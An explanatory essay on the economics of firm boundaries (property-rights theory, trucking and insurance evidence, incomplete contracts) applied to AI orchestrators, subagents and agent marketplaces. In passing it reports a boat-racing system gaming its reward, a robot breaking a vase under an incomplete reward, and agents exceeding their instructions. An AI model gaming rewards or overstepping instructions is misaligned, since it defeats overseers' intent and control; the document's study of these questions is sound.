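The chef would also learn the cuisine if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can invest 100 too, by studying the local islands to plan better trips, and this is also worth 240 to the passenger. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper has to share the 240 with both the chef and the passenger, so he doesn't invest. If the passenger owns it, both the chef and the skipper invest. The passenger should be the owner because everyone has to reach an agreement with him anyway.

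Another of their results is that assets which are useless apart should have the same owner. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull, and other passengers could now hire the yacht, the chef would need the skipper's agreement to earn anything from his skill, so he would get half of the 240. If he owned the hull as well, he would get all of it. The skipper would be no worse off as an investor, since he already needed the chef's agreement. If the passenger also had an investment to make, he would have to bargain with one owner instead of two.

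Unrelated assets should have separate owners, because an owner who adds nothing to a business can still bargain for a share of its returns. Hart and Moore use these results to explain why firms gain from growing at first and then lose from it. A firm starts by bringing complementary assets together, but as it keeps growing, it must take in managers whose work has little to do with the rest. This explains why there is a limit to a firm's size without relying on Coase's assumption that managers make more mistakes as the firm grows.

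This argument applies to assets other than people. Grossman and Hart point out that a client who buys a law firm with one lawyer in it may get no more out of the lawyer than before, because she can leave and take her skill with her. Hart and Moore go further and say that without some non-human asset it is unclear what a boss has authority over, since nobody can own a worker. AI agents don't fit this assumption well, because much of the security tester's knowledge is in its model and its memory, which somebody owns. If its memory is of little use with any other model, then under the theory one owner should hold both, as with the galley and the hull.

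### Evidence from insurance and trucks

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to insurance agents. An agent who sells a policy carefully and handles claims quickly makes the client more likely to renew. The insurer can reward this effort with a commission on renewals, but if it owns the client list, it can also raise its prices and drive the client away, and the agent then loses the commission. An agent who owns the list can move the client to another insurer. So agents should own the list where renewals depend heavily on their effort, as with car or fire insurance, and insurers should own it where clients rarely switch, as with life insurance.

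Figures from the United States fit this explanation. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of the premiums for property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% of those for life insurance. Within life insurance, these agents were more important for policies that needed renewing every few years than for policies that lasted a lifetime. This evidence is suggestive, but property and casualty insurance differs from life insurance in many other ways.

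Trucking provides a better test, because a new technology changed what contracts could cover. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied whether American truck drivers owned the trucks they drove. A driver who owns his truck has a reason to look after it, while one who doesn't may wear out the engine by speeding so that he can take a longer break and still arrive on time. But a driver who owns his truck can also refuse a return load and drive away, so the dispatcher has less reason to look for good ones. The driver may also waste time looking for other offers to strengthen his bargaining position.

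On-board computers began to spread in the late 1980s. The simpler kind cost about $500 and recorded speed, braking and fuel use, so a company could check how its drivers had treated the truck. More expensive systems also reported the truck's location and carried messages. If ownership was mainly a way to encourage careful driving, companies with these computers should have had less need for drivers who owned their trucks. The effect should have been strongest on long trips, where drivers have more chance to speed and rest.

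The worked example shows the same effect. In its second version, the specialist should own the rig. Now suppose that monitoring lets a contract fix the specialist's investment at the ideal level of 10, so that this investment produces 50 whoever owns the rig. The total is then 50 + 73.5 = 123.5 if the specialist owns the rig and 50 + 80 = 130 if the company does, so the company should own it.

Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The share driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. To test whether the computers contributed to this decline, they sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as those based in California that carried food long distances in refrigerated vans. Driver ownership fell more in the groups where more trucks got computers, and the relationship was strongest for long trips. Trucks with computers also used less fuel,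 and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owners, as one would expect if the computers changed how company drivers drove.

The return loads mattered as well. Drivers were more likely to own trucks that pulled logging, livestock and similar trailers, which usually come back empty and so give the driver and the dispatcher less to argue about. This is awkward for a crude version of transaction-cost economics, in which specialised equipment always leads to integration. (A more careful version survives, since a logging trailer suits one type of cargo but many different customers.)

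The study's main weakness is that companies chose which trucks to equip. A company that had already decided to replace its owner-drivers with employees would have had a good reason to buy computers, so some of the causation may run the other way. Following the same groups over time removes fixed differences between them, but not this problem. The fuel results make the monitoring explanation more believable, and on the whole the study is good evidence that better monitoring can shift ownership away from the person who does the work.

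However, better information doesn't always make firms larger. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied whether businesses with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired a trucking company. On-board computer features that improved drivers' incentives led more businesses to use their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers put trucks to good use led more of them to hire. Similarly, a tool that records everything a contracted agent does might make owning the agent more attractive, while a tool that finds the best available agent for each job might make hiring more attractive.

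### Could a cleverer contract make ownership irrelevant?

The theory depends on the assumption that contracts are incomplete, which Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole questioned in 1999. The people in these models can't describe the future well enough to write a full contract, yet they can predict their payoffs well enough to choose their investments. Maskin and Tirole argued that people with that much foresight can write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the details later.

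Suppose the company will need some security test that nobody can describe yet. It will be worth $1,400 to the company if the specialist has invested well and $1,000 if it hasn't. Both sides will know which is true, but a court won't. They could sign a contract with these rules:

- The company reports what the test is worth and pays that amount.
- If it reports $1,000, the specialist can challenge the report. The company then pays a fine of $900 and can buy the test for $1,200.
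- If the company buys at that price, the test was evidently worth more than $1,000, and the specialist receives the fine.
- If the company refuses, its fine goes to charity, and the specialist has to pay a $900 fine as well.

A company that lies about a $1,400 test is challenged, buys the test for $1,200 and ends up $700 worse off than if it had told the truth. A specialist who challenges a true report loses $900 and the sale. So the company tells the truth, and the specialist receives the full value of its investment. The specialist therefore invests the right amount whether or not it owns the rig, even though nobody described the test in advance.

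Grossman and Hart partly anticipated the problem in a footnote. They imagined a future with many possible situations, each of which calls for different actions on different machines. A manager can estimate the average benefit without going through every situation, but a contract would have to describe each one. This explains why people don't write contracts that list every situation, but it doesn't resolve Maskin and Tirole's argument, because their contract doesn't need such a list.

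The better reply is that people can renegotiate. Suppose the company lies about the $1,400 test and the specialist challenges it. The company can refuse to pay $1,200, wait, and then offer to split the value by paying only $700. The specialist will probably accept, since otherwise it sells nothing. The company's refusal therefore no longer proves that the report was true, and a specialist who expects this won't dare to challenge it. Hart and Moore had suggested in 1990 that contracts of this kind would be of limited use if people could threaten not to trade. In a later paper, also from 1999, they showed that when people can't commit not to renegotiate, and the future is complicated enough, a contract may be hardly better than no contract. Philippe Aghion and colleagues added in 2012 that such schemes can also fail if each side is even slightly unsure what the other knows.

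Maskin and Tirole seem to be right that difficulty describing the future isn't enough to make ownership matter. The theory must also assume that people can't rule out renegotiation. This is reasonable for companies, because the parties to a contract can usually change it if both agree. It may be less safe for AI agents that pay each other through software neither can alter, though their owners could still make a side deal. Moore doesn't think the criticism defeats the theory, but he admits that after 25 years economists still had no "watertight theory of contractual incompleteness".

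He is more worried that the predictions depend on how people bargain. In the worked example, a good fallback always earns its owner a better deal. But a fallback might matter only if it beats half of the total, since otherwise the threat to leave isn't believable. Under this rule, ownership makes no difference in the second version of the example, because neither side's fallback beats half of the total and each side takes half. The specialist invests 5, the company invests 7, and together they produce 111 whoever owns the rig. Anyone who applies the theory to a real case therefore needs to know whether the parties could plausibly walk away.

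### The missing managers

Coase was interested in managers who direct other people's work, but the property-rights theory doesn't include any. Hart and Moore acknowledge that in their model an employer never has to tell an employee what to do, because the employee works it out for himself. Holmstrom and Roberts observe in *The Boundaries of the Firm Revisited* (1998) that economists had shifted their attention from Coase's coordination problems to incentives, especially hold-up.

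The theory also explains little about large companies. In *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, Holmstrom (1999) argues that the theory, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) add in *Theory of firm scope* that when two big companies merge, the chief executives often own little of either company before or after. The theory also describes the company behind an orchestrator better than the orchestrator itself, because the orchestrator normally owns nothing. Hart and Moore acknowledge that their model can't explain why owners delegate control.

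Later economists have tried to give managers a role in the theory again. Dessein (2012), in *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries*, describes two ways to do this while still defining a firm by residual control over assets. In the first, a supplier can work to cut its own costs, but it can also take steps that raise its costs and help the rest of the buyer's business, such as making a part fit better with other parts. A manager knows which of these steps are worthwhile and asks for them. An independent supplier tends to refuse because it pays its own costs. An employee has less reason to keep costs down, which also makes him more willing to follow directions. Buying from an independent supplier is therefore better when keeping costs down matters most, and employing the supplier is better when the parts have to fit together.

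This model also complicates the lesson from the trucks. If costs become easier to measure, a firm can reward its employees for saving money, which favours doing the work inside. But it can also repay an outside supplier for the cost of a special request, which favours buying. Dessein shows that the first effect tends to be larger when thrift matters a lot, and the second when coordination does.

In the second approach, owners make the main decisions themselves but depend on the people below them for information. Imagine two business units, each run by an employee who has private information about it and wants it to do well. If one person owns both units, she can coordinate their decisions, but each employee will slant his reports to favour his own unit, so she decides with poor information. If the units have separate owners, each employee wants the same thing as his owner and reports honestly,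 but the two owners may fail to coordinate.

An orchestrator with two coding subagents could have the same difficulty if each subagent gets credit only for its own part of the app. The orchestrator can order both to use the same calendar format, but it has to rely on their summaries to know what the change would break.

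## Do AI agents favour outside hiring or work kept inside?

Theory alone doesn't settle whether AI agents favour outside hiring or work kept inside, because they lower the cost of both. They can find outside suppliers, bargain with them and check the results. They can also help direct work inside the firm by passing on instructions, tracking progress and summarising it.

### When both costs fall

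In the earlier example, the orchestrator kept ten of the twelve tasks inside when buying cost $7 a task, and six when it cost $5. Now suppose that AI also makes it easier for the orchestrator to keep track of its own work, so that the *k*th task costs 2 + 0.25*k* dollars inside instead of 2 + 0.5*k*. The orchestrator should keep tasks inside as long as

2 + 0.25*k* ≤ 5,

which holds up to *k* = 12. All twelve tasks stay inside, more than the original ten, even though buying is cheaper than it was. The whole job costs $43.50, down from $61.50.

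The cutoff *k*\* = (*p* + *t* − *a*)/*b* rises when the slope *b* falls by a larger proportion than the numerator. Here the numerator fell by 40%, from 5 to 3, and *b* fell by 50%, so more tasks stayed inside. If *b* had also fallen by 40%, ten tasks would have stayed inside, as before. If it had fallen by only 20%, seven would have.

Cheaper models don't necessarily move the boundary. A subagent and a contracted agent often run on similar models, so a price cut by the model's vendor lowers both *a*, the base cost of inside work, and *p*, the seller's price. If both fall by a dollar, *k*\* stays the same. AI therefore favours one side only if it changes the cost of dealing with outsiders and the cost of supervising insiders by different amounts.

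### The case for more outside hiring

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues start from transaction costs. AI agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and, since its time isn't scarce, bargain for as long as the computing costs are worth paying. For example, it could start negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they focus mainly on consumers and don't work out how much firms would shrink.

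Lower bargaining costs could also bring in suppliers that used to be too small to be worth negotiating with. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that companies can't afford to negotiate with every supplier individually, and that automation extends bargaining to the rest. Automation also repeats any systematic mistake across all of those deals. According to MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), a platform that students built for farmers and food buyers can cut the time to reach a deal from days to 22 seconds. At that speed, it might be worth negotiating over a job as small as a single icon for the booking app.

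However, Shahidi and colleagues expect new frictions, including congestion. If it costs almost nothing to bid, every testing agent may bid for every job, and the orchestrator has to sort through all the bids. Employers already have this problem with AI-written job applications. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare, and a single seller can use fake identities to pose as many. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had predicted that it would eliminate them. Some of the likely remedies, such as a charge for each listing or message, would restore part of the transaction cost that agents had removed.

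A more specific argument for outside hiring comes from papers on the "headless" firm. Programmers call software headless if its user interface is separate from the part that does the work. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, apply the idea to whole companies. (This is Tassilo Klein, not the Klein of the Fisher Body dispute.) They picture an hourglass, with a personalised interface at the top, a thin layer of shared protocols in the middle, and a market of specialised agents at the bottom. They disclose that they both founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

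Their argument begins with the number of connections. If each of twelve agents needs its own link to each of the others, someone has to maintain 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 links, and a thirteenth agent adds twelve more. If every agent connects once to a shared protocol, there are only twelve links, and a thirteenth agent adds one. The cost of checking the work then becomes decisive. Leaving out constants, they write the cost of checking a job with *k* suppliers as

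*k*^γ + *qk*².

The first term covers checks on each supplier's work on its own. Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1, because the same tests can serve many jobs. The second term covers checks that the suppliers' results agree with each other, and *q* is the share of suppliers whose results need to agree. In the booking app, the login page, the calendar and the records must all identify the same patient, but the illustrations and the reminder emails hardly need to agree. Suppose γ is 0.5. If nothing has to agree, checking costs 2 units for a job with four suppliers and 4 units for a job with sixteen. If *q* is 0.1, the costs rise to 3.6 and 29.6 units.

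Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect the hourglass to work for research or drafting, and to fail for tightly connected systems such as a bank's core ledger. They make two predictions that someone could test with company records:

- Adding one more supplier should take about the same effort however many there already are.
- The total cost of coordination per task should stay roughly stable as the number of suppliers grows.

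So far the paper offers only early signs, such as the ease of swapping one search provider for another. It also admits that γ < 1 is assumed rather than derived.

A bigger problem is that the model compares two ways of connecting separate components, not buying work from outside with directing it inside. A company can connect its own subagents through the same protocol, so going from 66 links to twelve saves money inside the company too. Klein and Wieczorek need another argument to show that cheaper connections lead to smaller firms, and they base it on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. A legal research agent with hundreds of clients can spread the cost of following new rulings across all of them, while a company with its own agent pays the full cost itself. They accept that AI also makes hierarchies easier to run, and conclude that fields where knowledge changes fast, such as law and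 software, will break up into specialists, while stable ones such as logistics will consolidate. This seems plausible, but it depends on specialists having something that a general model can't pick up by reading the new rulings.

### The case for keeping work inside

An orchestrator that hires an outside agent also leaves several choices to it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that chooses which model to run and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) to use. The buyer can't easily tell whether the agent chose well. A supplier who charges by the token has little reason to use fewer of them. If the price is fixed, the supplier has a reason to use the cheapest model whose work the buyer will accept.

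The paper considers contracts that pay the agent a share of the value it produces, which can lead the agent to spend too little on the work. Suppose a security test is worth 20√*x* dollars if the tester spends *x* dollars on computing. The best amount to spend is $100, which produces $200 of value and a net gain of $100. A tester who receives half of the value stops at $25, because each further dollar of computing would earn it less than a dollar, and the net gain falls to $75. With a subagent, the orchestrator or its developer can choose the model and the budget directly.

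These problems shrink if the buyer can check the result cheaply. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, use this to predict which services specialised AI companies can safely sell as components for other people's agents. A service works as a component if checking it is cheap and someone else can take responsibility for it. Extracting figures from invoices is an example. An audit opinion isn't, because its value depends on the evidence behind it, on earlier judgements, and on a named accountant who signs it. They think a single firm should keep such work together. (That firm may still be a supplier from the customer's point of view.)

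They also warn about "rule debt". When a company moves its rules out of a managed system and into prompts for various agents, each prompt becomes an informal policy document. If the dental clinics change their rule on who may see a child's records, someone has to find, update and test every prompt that contains the old rule. Keeping the work inside doesn't prevent this by itself, since subagents run on prompts too, but at least the company can search them all.

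Outside agents also need information about the job, which is harder to provide for some jobs than others. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain, but a buyer cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout, and may not be able to list them. Similarly, a security test is easy to buy if "find ways into this server" is enough instruction, but hard to buy if the tester first has to learn which clinics share receptionists and why.

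Even when the orchestrator can explain all this, there may be reasons not to. *Cores and Seams* suggests that revealing context could become the new transaction cost. A fork, which copies the main agent's conversation, gets the context without exposing it to another supplier, although the company that runs the model usually handles the text either way. Suppliers also have secrets to protect. Hydari and Muzaffar note that an orchestrator can see which outside tools its users rely on and where those tools fail, which helps it replace them. Where the terms allow, it could also train a model on the tools' outputs. A specialist that expects this might hold back its best methods or charge more for them.

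AI can also make inside work cheaper by lowering production costs. In early 2026 investors worried that companies would use coding agents to write software they had previously bought, and an index of American software shares fell by about 25% in three months. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, thinks the worry was overdone. By common estimates, 60–80% of the lifetime cost of business software comes after the initial development. If development makes up 30% of the lifetime cost and AI cuts development costs by four-fifths, the total falls by only 24%. AI may cut maintenance costs too, but software vendors can use the same tools.

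Klotz expects companies to build more of their simple utilities and of the custom programs that set them apart, but to keep buying regulated and critical systems. The prediction about simple utilities is surprising because, in transaction-cost economics, standard products are the easiest things to buy. Writing a small tool may now cost less than choosing a supplier. The company owns the code it builds but still relies on an outside AI provider to write and maintain it, so Klotz classes the arrangement as a hybrid of hierarchy and market.

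### What happens when AI agents trade

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how large these costs are. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents had trouble with the first step, finding a good supplier. The researchers simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted certain dishes and features, such as outdoor seating, at a low price, and a purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing.

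When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. As the lists grew from three results to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying fast helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as having a better product.

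An orchestrator with this habit would hire the quickest tester instead of the best one. These models are more than a year old, so the size of the effect is probably out of date, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the effect came partly from the design of their market. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that agents will search every option just because searching takes little effort.

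The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) bargained over real goods. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them on the company's Slack, without asking anyone to approve the deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people rated the deals as fair on average.

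Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of roughly $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

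The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. This matters when a company chooses between making and buying, because it can't allow for a cost it doesn't see. If the security tester's agent bargains better than the orchestrator, the company will overpay and may still think outside work is a good deal. Agents can also lack information about the people they buy for. After an interview of less than ten minutes, one employee's agent knew his taste very well but evidently didn't know what he owned, and it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

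*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this question. In its market, 25 agents hired one another for real work, such as editing documents and analysing data, drawn from a pool of 234 tasks. The agents used five models, mostly small and cheap, and each had one of five skills, such as coding or data science. Agents posted tasks and others made sealed bids. The buyer had to pay at least half of the winning bid, and decided after seeing the work whether to pay the rest. Every six rounds, the researchers removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

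For comparison, the same agents did all of their own tasks. The market produced higher-quality work, and its surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus the cost of computing) was 1.58 times as high.

But buying was costly, because every decision to bid, select or pay used tokens, and these decisions cost as much for a small contract as for a large one. The researchers set the value of a task at five times its normal computing cost, or more if it was hard, but single-task contracts still weren't viable, so they used contracts for ten similar tasks instead. If the decisions cost $2 and each task brings a gain of 50 cents, a contract has to cover four tasks to break even. Coase's reason for signing one long contract instead of many short ones apparently applies to software too.

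Buyers could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but they judged anything in between poorly. For work that scored above zero but below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Buyers also underpaid for 14% of the work that was good enough. Instructions to be honest or cooperative didn't reliably help. The agents coped by returning to partners they knew, which made their trade a little more like a firm and less like a market. When the researchers let agents see which model their partners used, trade between different models fell sharply, with no gain in overall quality.

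Liu and colleagues show that trade between agents can beat self-sufficiency, but their comparison is biased towards the market because each self-sufficient agent had only one skill and couldn't use any other agent's. An orchestrator can give each subagent different instructions and tools, so it can get much of the benefit of specialisation without buying anything. The agents in the market also couldn't do their own tasks, so none of them chose between making and buying. A fairer test would give an orchestrator subagents with all five skills and let it hire from the same market. If it still did better by hiring, that would be good evidence for the headless firm.

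### How many pieces should the work be in?

Guarraci treats buying and directing as parts of a single problem, which is where to divide up a system that handles information. In his definition, an agent's boundary separates an internal control loop, with its own observations, tools and permissions, from the interfaces through which it deals with everything else. Two agents should merge if

*S* + *L* + *C* when merged < *S* + *L* + *C* when separate.

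Here *S* is expected surprise, meaning how badly an agent's picture of the situation fits the facts. *L* is the expected loss from bad actions, and *C* is the cost of coordination and oversight. Suppose surprises and mistakes cost the orchestrator and the tester $4 a job when they are separate and $2 when merged, while coordination costs $2 when separate and $5 when merged. They should stay separate, because the total is $6 a job when separate and $7 when merged. If the clinics start changing their requirements every week, and surprises and mistakes rise to $6 a job for the separate agents, the total for staying separate rises to $8 and they should merge.

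The inequality can't be wrong, because it is only a rule for choosing the lower-cost arrangement. The hard part is measuring its terms. Guarraci warns that surprise often matters only because it leads to bad actions, so including both would count the same harm twice.

Guarraci's capacity threshold is also true by definition, and he says openly that it holds "by construction". He defines a required rate, the smallest amount of information per decision that has to cross a boundary for separate agents to do as well as merged ones. Separation therefore makes decisions worse exactly when the interface can't carry that much information.

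He also proves how quickly the loss from being separate shrinks as the tester sends more information. Suppose knowing everything the tester knows would be worth $16 a job to the orchestrator. If the tester can send one bit per decision, the loss falls from $16 to $4. With two bits it falls to $1, and each further bit divides it by four. So even a narrow interface may preserve most of the value of the tester's information. The proof needs strong assumptions, though. All the quantities must follow a joint normal distribution, the harm from an error must grow with its square, and messages must go one way in long, efficiently coded batches. The loss also never reaches zero in this case, so no finite interface meets the threshold.

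Guarraci's most practical result concerns the number of units. Suppose that keeping everything in one unit costs *A*, and that this cost comes from pairs of components that have to stay consistent with each other. Splitting the work into *m* equal units cuts the internal cost to *A*/*m*, because only pairs within the same unit still count. But each unit also needs an interface, which costs *B*. The total is

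*A*/*m* + *Bm*,

which is lowest when *m* = √(*A*/*B*). If *A* is 100 and *B* is 4, the best number of units is √25 = 5, and the total cost is 40. If agents cut the interface cost to 1, the best number rises to √100 = 10, and the total falls to 20.

This answer assumes that every interface costs the same and loses nothing important, and that each unit deals with only a few others. If every unit has to deal with every other, interface costs grow with *m*² and the square root becomes a cube root. The same cut in *B* then raises the best whole number of units only from two to four.

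Guarraci's calculation also lowers only the interface cost. If AI lowers the cost of internal coordination too, so that *A* falls from 100 to 25, the best number of units returns to √25 = 5. And the rule doesn't determine who should control the units. Ten units could be ten contracted agents or ten subagents of one orchestrator. Lower interface costs are therefore a reason to divide work more finely, but not in themselves a reason to buy it from outside.

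Guarraci has tested the ideas only in a stylised simulation. He proposes studying support tickets and counting how often the receiving team has to ask for more information, as a measure of how much the handover left out. The same count would be useful for orchestrators.

### Signs to look for

A company could observe most of the relevant conditions in its own records, before it knows which arrangement will turn out cheaper.

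| What to observe | Buying should win if | Keeping work inside should win if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of checking a result | It is a small part of the cost of the task | It is close to the cost of redoing the task |
| Questions after the order | The worker rarely needs to ask for more | The worker keeps asking, or needs secrets |
| Links with other tasks | The result can change without affecting them | Many results have to agree |
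| Size of the order | One agreement covers many similar tasks | Tasks are small and all different |
| Specialist knowledge | It changes fast and outsiders keep up better | It is stable, or a general model already has it |
| Blame for mistakes | The supplier can accept it and pay | It stays with the buyer |

The signs will often conflict. Security testing needs private knowledge of the app, which favours a subagent, but new kinds of attack appear all the time, which favours a specialist with many customers. Hydari and Muzaffar would split such a job where responsibility passes from one party to another. The orchestrator could buy a standard scan for known attacks, whose findings it can reproduce on the trial copy. It would keep the tests that depend on how the clinics work, and the company would decide whether the app is safe to release.

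## When has an orchestrator absorbed another AI agent?

An orchestrator absorbs another agent when it gains effective residual control, the power to decide whatever the agent's orders leave open. This can happen gradually. The testing firm might first agree to keep its agent's notes on the company's servers, then let the orchestrator choose the tests, and later let it rewrite the agent's prompt. Knowing which parts of an agent someone can control, and who usually controls them, helps to show when absorption is complete.

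### What there is to control

| Part or power | What it affects | Who usually has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets) | What the model can do and how it tends to behave | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer has published them |
| Computing power | Whether the agent runs, and how fast | The company that hosts the model, and whoever pays the bill |
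| Memory | What the agent knows about earlier jobs | Whoever runs the storage |
| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | Which accounts and files it can reach | The account holder, though the platform behind the account can refuse |
| Tools | What it can do besides write text | Whoever set the agent up, and the operators of outside tools |
| Instructions | What it tries to do | The developer, the deployer and the orchestrator, each at a different level |
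| Copying | How many can work at once | Any paying user can start more instances, but copying the model itself takes the weights |
| Altering | How it behaves next time | The developer through training, and the deployer through prompts, tools and memory |
| Stopping | Whether it carries on | The orchestrator for its own subagents, and anyone above it in the chain |

The usual chain has four links. A developer trains the model. A deployer, which here is the company that ordered the app, puts the model to work, chooses its tools and supplies its passwords. The deployer passes some of its power to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator passes a smaller part to each subagent. The security tester is at the end of another chain, which runs from a developer through the testing firm. (Both chains may start with the same developer, who could then cut off everyone at once.)

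Authority should narrow each time it is delegated. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a permission system in which a person delegates authority to an agent, which may pass on part of it. Each grant can carry conditions, such as applying only to one region, allowing a fixed number of further handovers, or needing approval from several people. The system limits which resources an agent can reach because that is easier than restricting everything it might do.

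*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates this kind of delegation from ownership. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. After the permission lapses, Alice is still the agent's accountable owner. An orchestrator's power over its subagents is normally delegated too, so the company can take it back.

Credentials involve a party outside the chain. Suppose the clinics keep their appointments on a calendar service, and the orchestrator logs in for them. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent for things she could do by hand. If the service can refuse access to agents, it has residual control over how the clinics use their accounts, and it can hold up anyone who has built an agent around those accounts.

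Zhang and Xu model this with Shapley bargaining, in which each party gets its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. Suppose automated booking is worth $90 a month if the clinic, the agent's provider and the calendar service cooperate, and nothing if any of them refuses. Each gets $30. If the provider could add $30 of value by spending $12, it would get only $10 of the gain, so it wouldn't spend the money.

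Now suppose the clinic has a right to use the agent, and can get $60 of value with the provider even if the service won't cooperate. The service's share falls to $10, and the clinic and the provider get $40 each. If the provider's improvement adds $30 with or without the service's help, the provider now gets $15 of that, so it makes the improvement.

Zhang and Xu propose that platforms should have to admit agents that meet a standard for security, records and revocable permission, but could refuse the rest. They don't want an unlimited right of access, because a provider doesn't bear all the harm that a careless agent causes. Their simulations only illustrate the model, but the basic point is sound. It means an orchestrator could control an agent completely and still need a calendar service's permission to use that service.

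### A worker that somebody can own

In many human firms, the most valuable assets are people, who can resign. Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001), give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors, worried about the agency's direction, cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned the agency but had lost much of what made it valuable.

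An AI agent's skill is in its weights, memory and instructions, and a firm can own all of these. A firm that owns an agent can stop using it and later start an identical one. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, whereas people find it slow and difficult to pass on what they know. In principle, the firm can choose its agents' preferences too. Hart and Moore doubted that a boss has authority without some non-human asset, but an AI agent can be both the worker and that asset.

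A specialist may also be reluctant to build up a skill that the customer can keep. In the earlier test rig example, the total value was 133.5 if the company owned the rig and 121.5 if the specialist did, so the company was the better owner. That assumed the specialist's knowledge would be worth nothing to the company after they parted. Suppose instead that the knowledge is in a memory file that comes with the rig, and that each unit of it is worth 6 to the company without the specialist. If the company owns the rig, the specialist now gains only ½(10 − 6) = 2 from each extra unit, instead of 5, and invests 2. The company still invests 12. The total falls to 18 + 96 = 114, which is less than 121.5, so the specialist should own the rig and its memory.

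The loss disappears if the agent learns by doing the work, because nobody has to make an effort that a contract can't require. A company therefore has a better case for claiming an agent's memory if the memory fills up automatically than if a specialist has to select and check what goes into it.

### Who fills the gaps in the instructions?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, to a contract. Both have gaps, for much the same reasons. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

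Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference between people and machines with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't account for vases. A person with an equally short contract would walk around it. She knows that law and custom add terms to her contract, and that she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms like these, since no designer can write them all down.

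Current language models have learned many of these norms from text and later training, so an agent running on one would probably spare the vase. But relying on learned norms affects who has residual control. Suppose the security tester comes across patients' names and its order doesn't mention whether to keep them. If the agent asks, the orchestrator or the testing firm can decide. If it doesn't ask, whether it keeps the names depends largely on how the developer trained the model, even though the developer has never heard of the booking app.

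One remedy in economics is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that whoever makes the important decisions also receives the profit. For an AI system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this to mean a reward based on the wider results of its work. A system that labels photographs on a social network, for example, might also be rewarded for how many people use the network and penalised for bad publicity. A coding subagent could similarly be rewarded for completed bookings and fewer complaints, as well as for passing its tests. But these results arrive weeks after the subagent has shut down, so they can only shape the training of later subagents.

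### Deciding without owning

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose between projects that look the same at first. The boss learns which is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because a blind choice could be much worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

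The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the company investigates well enough to judge 20% of the technical choices in its app, and the orchestrator can judge 80%. The company decides 20% of the choices, and the orchestrator decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 64%, even though it owns nothing and the company signs off on every choice. Busy bosses have less time to investigate, so they lose more real authority. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, so software may also make decisions that nobody meant to delegate to it.

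The company could investigate more often, but this can backfire. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. Suppose his effort falls so that *e* = 1 − *E*, the boss's favourite project is worth $100 to her, and his favourite is worth $90 to her on average. Her expected value is

100*E* + 90(1 − *E*)².

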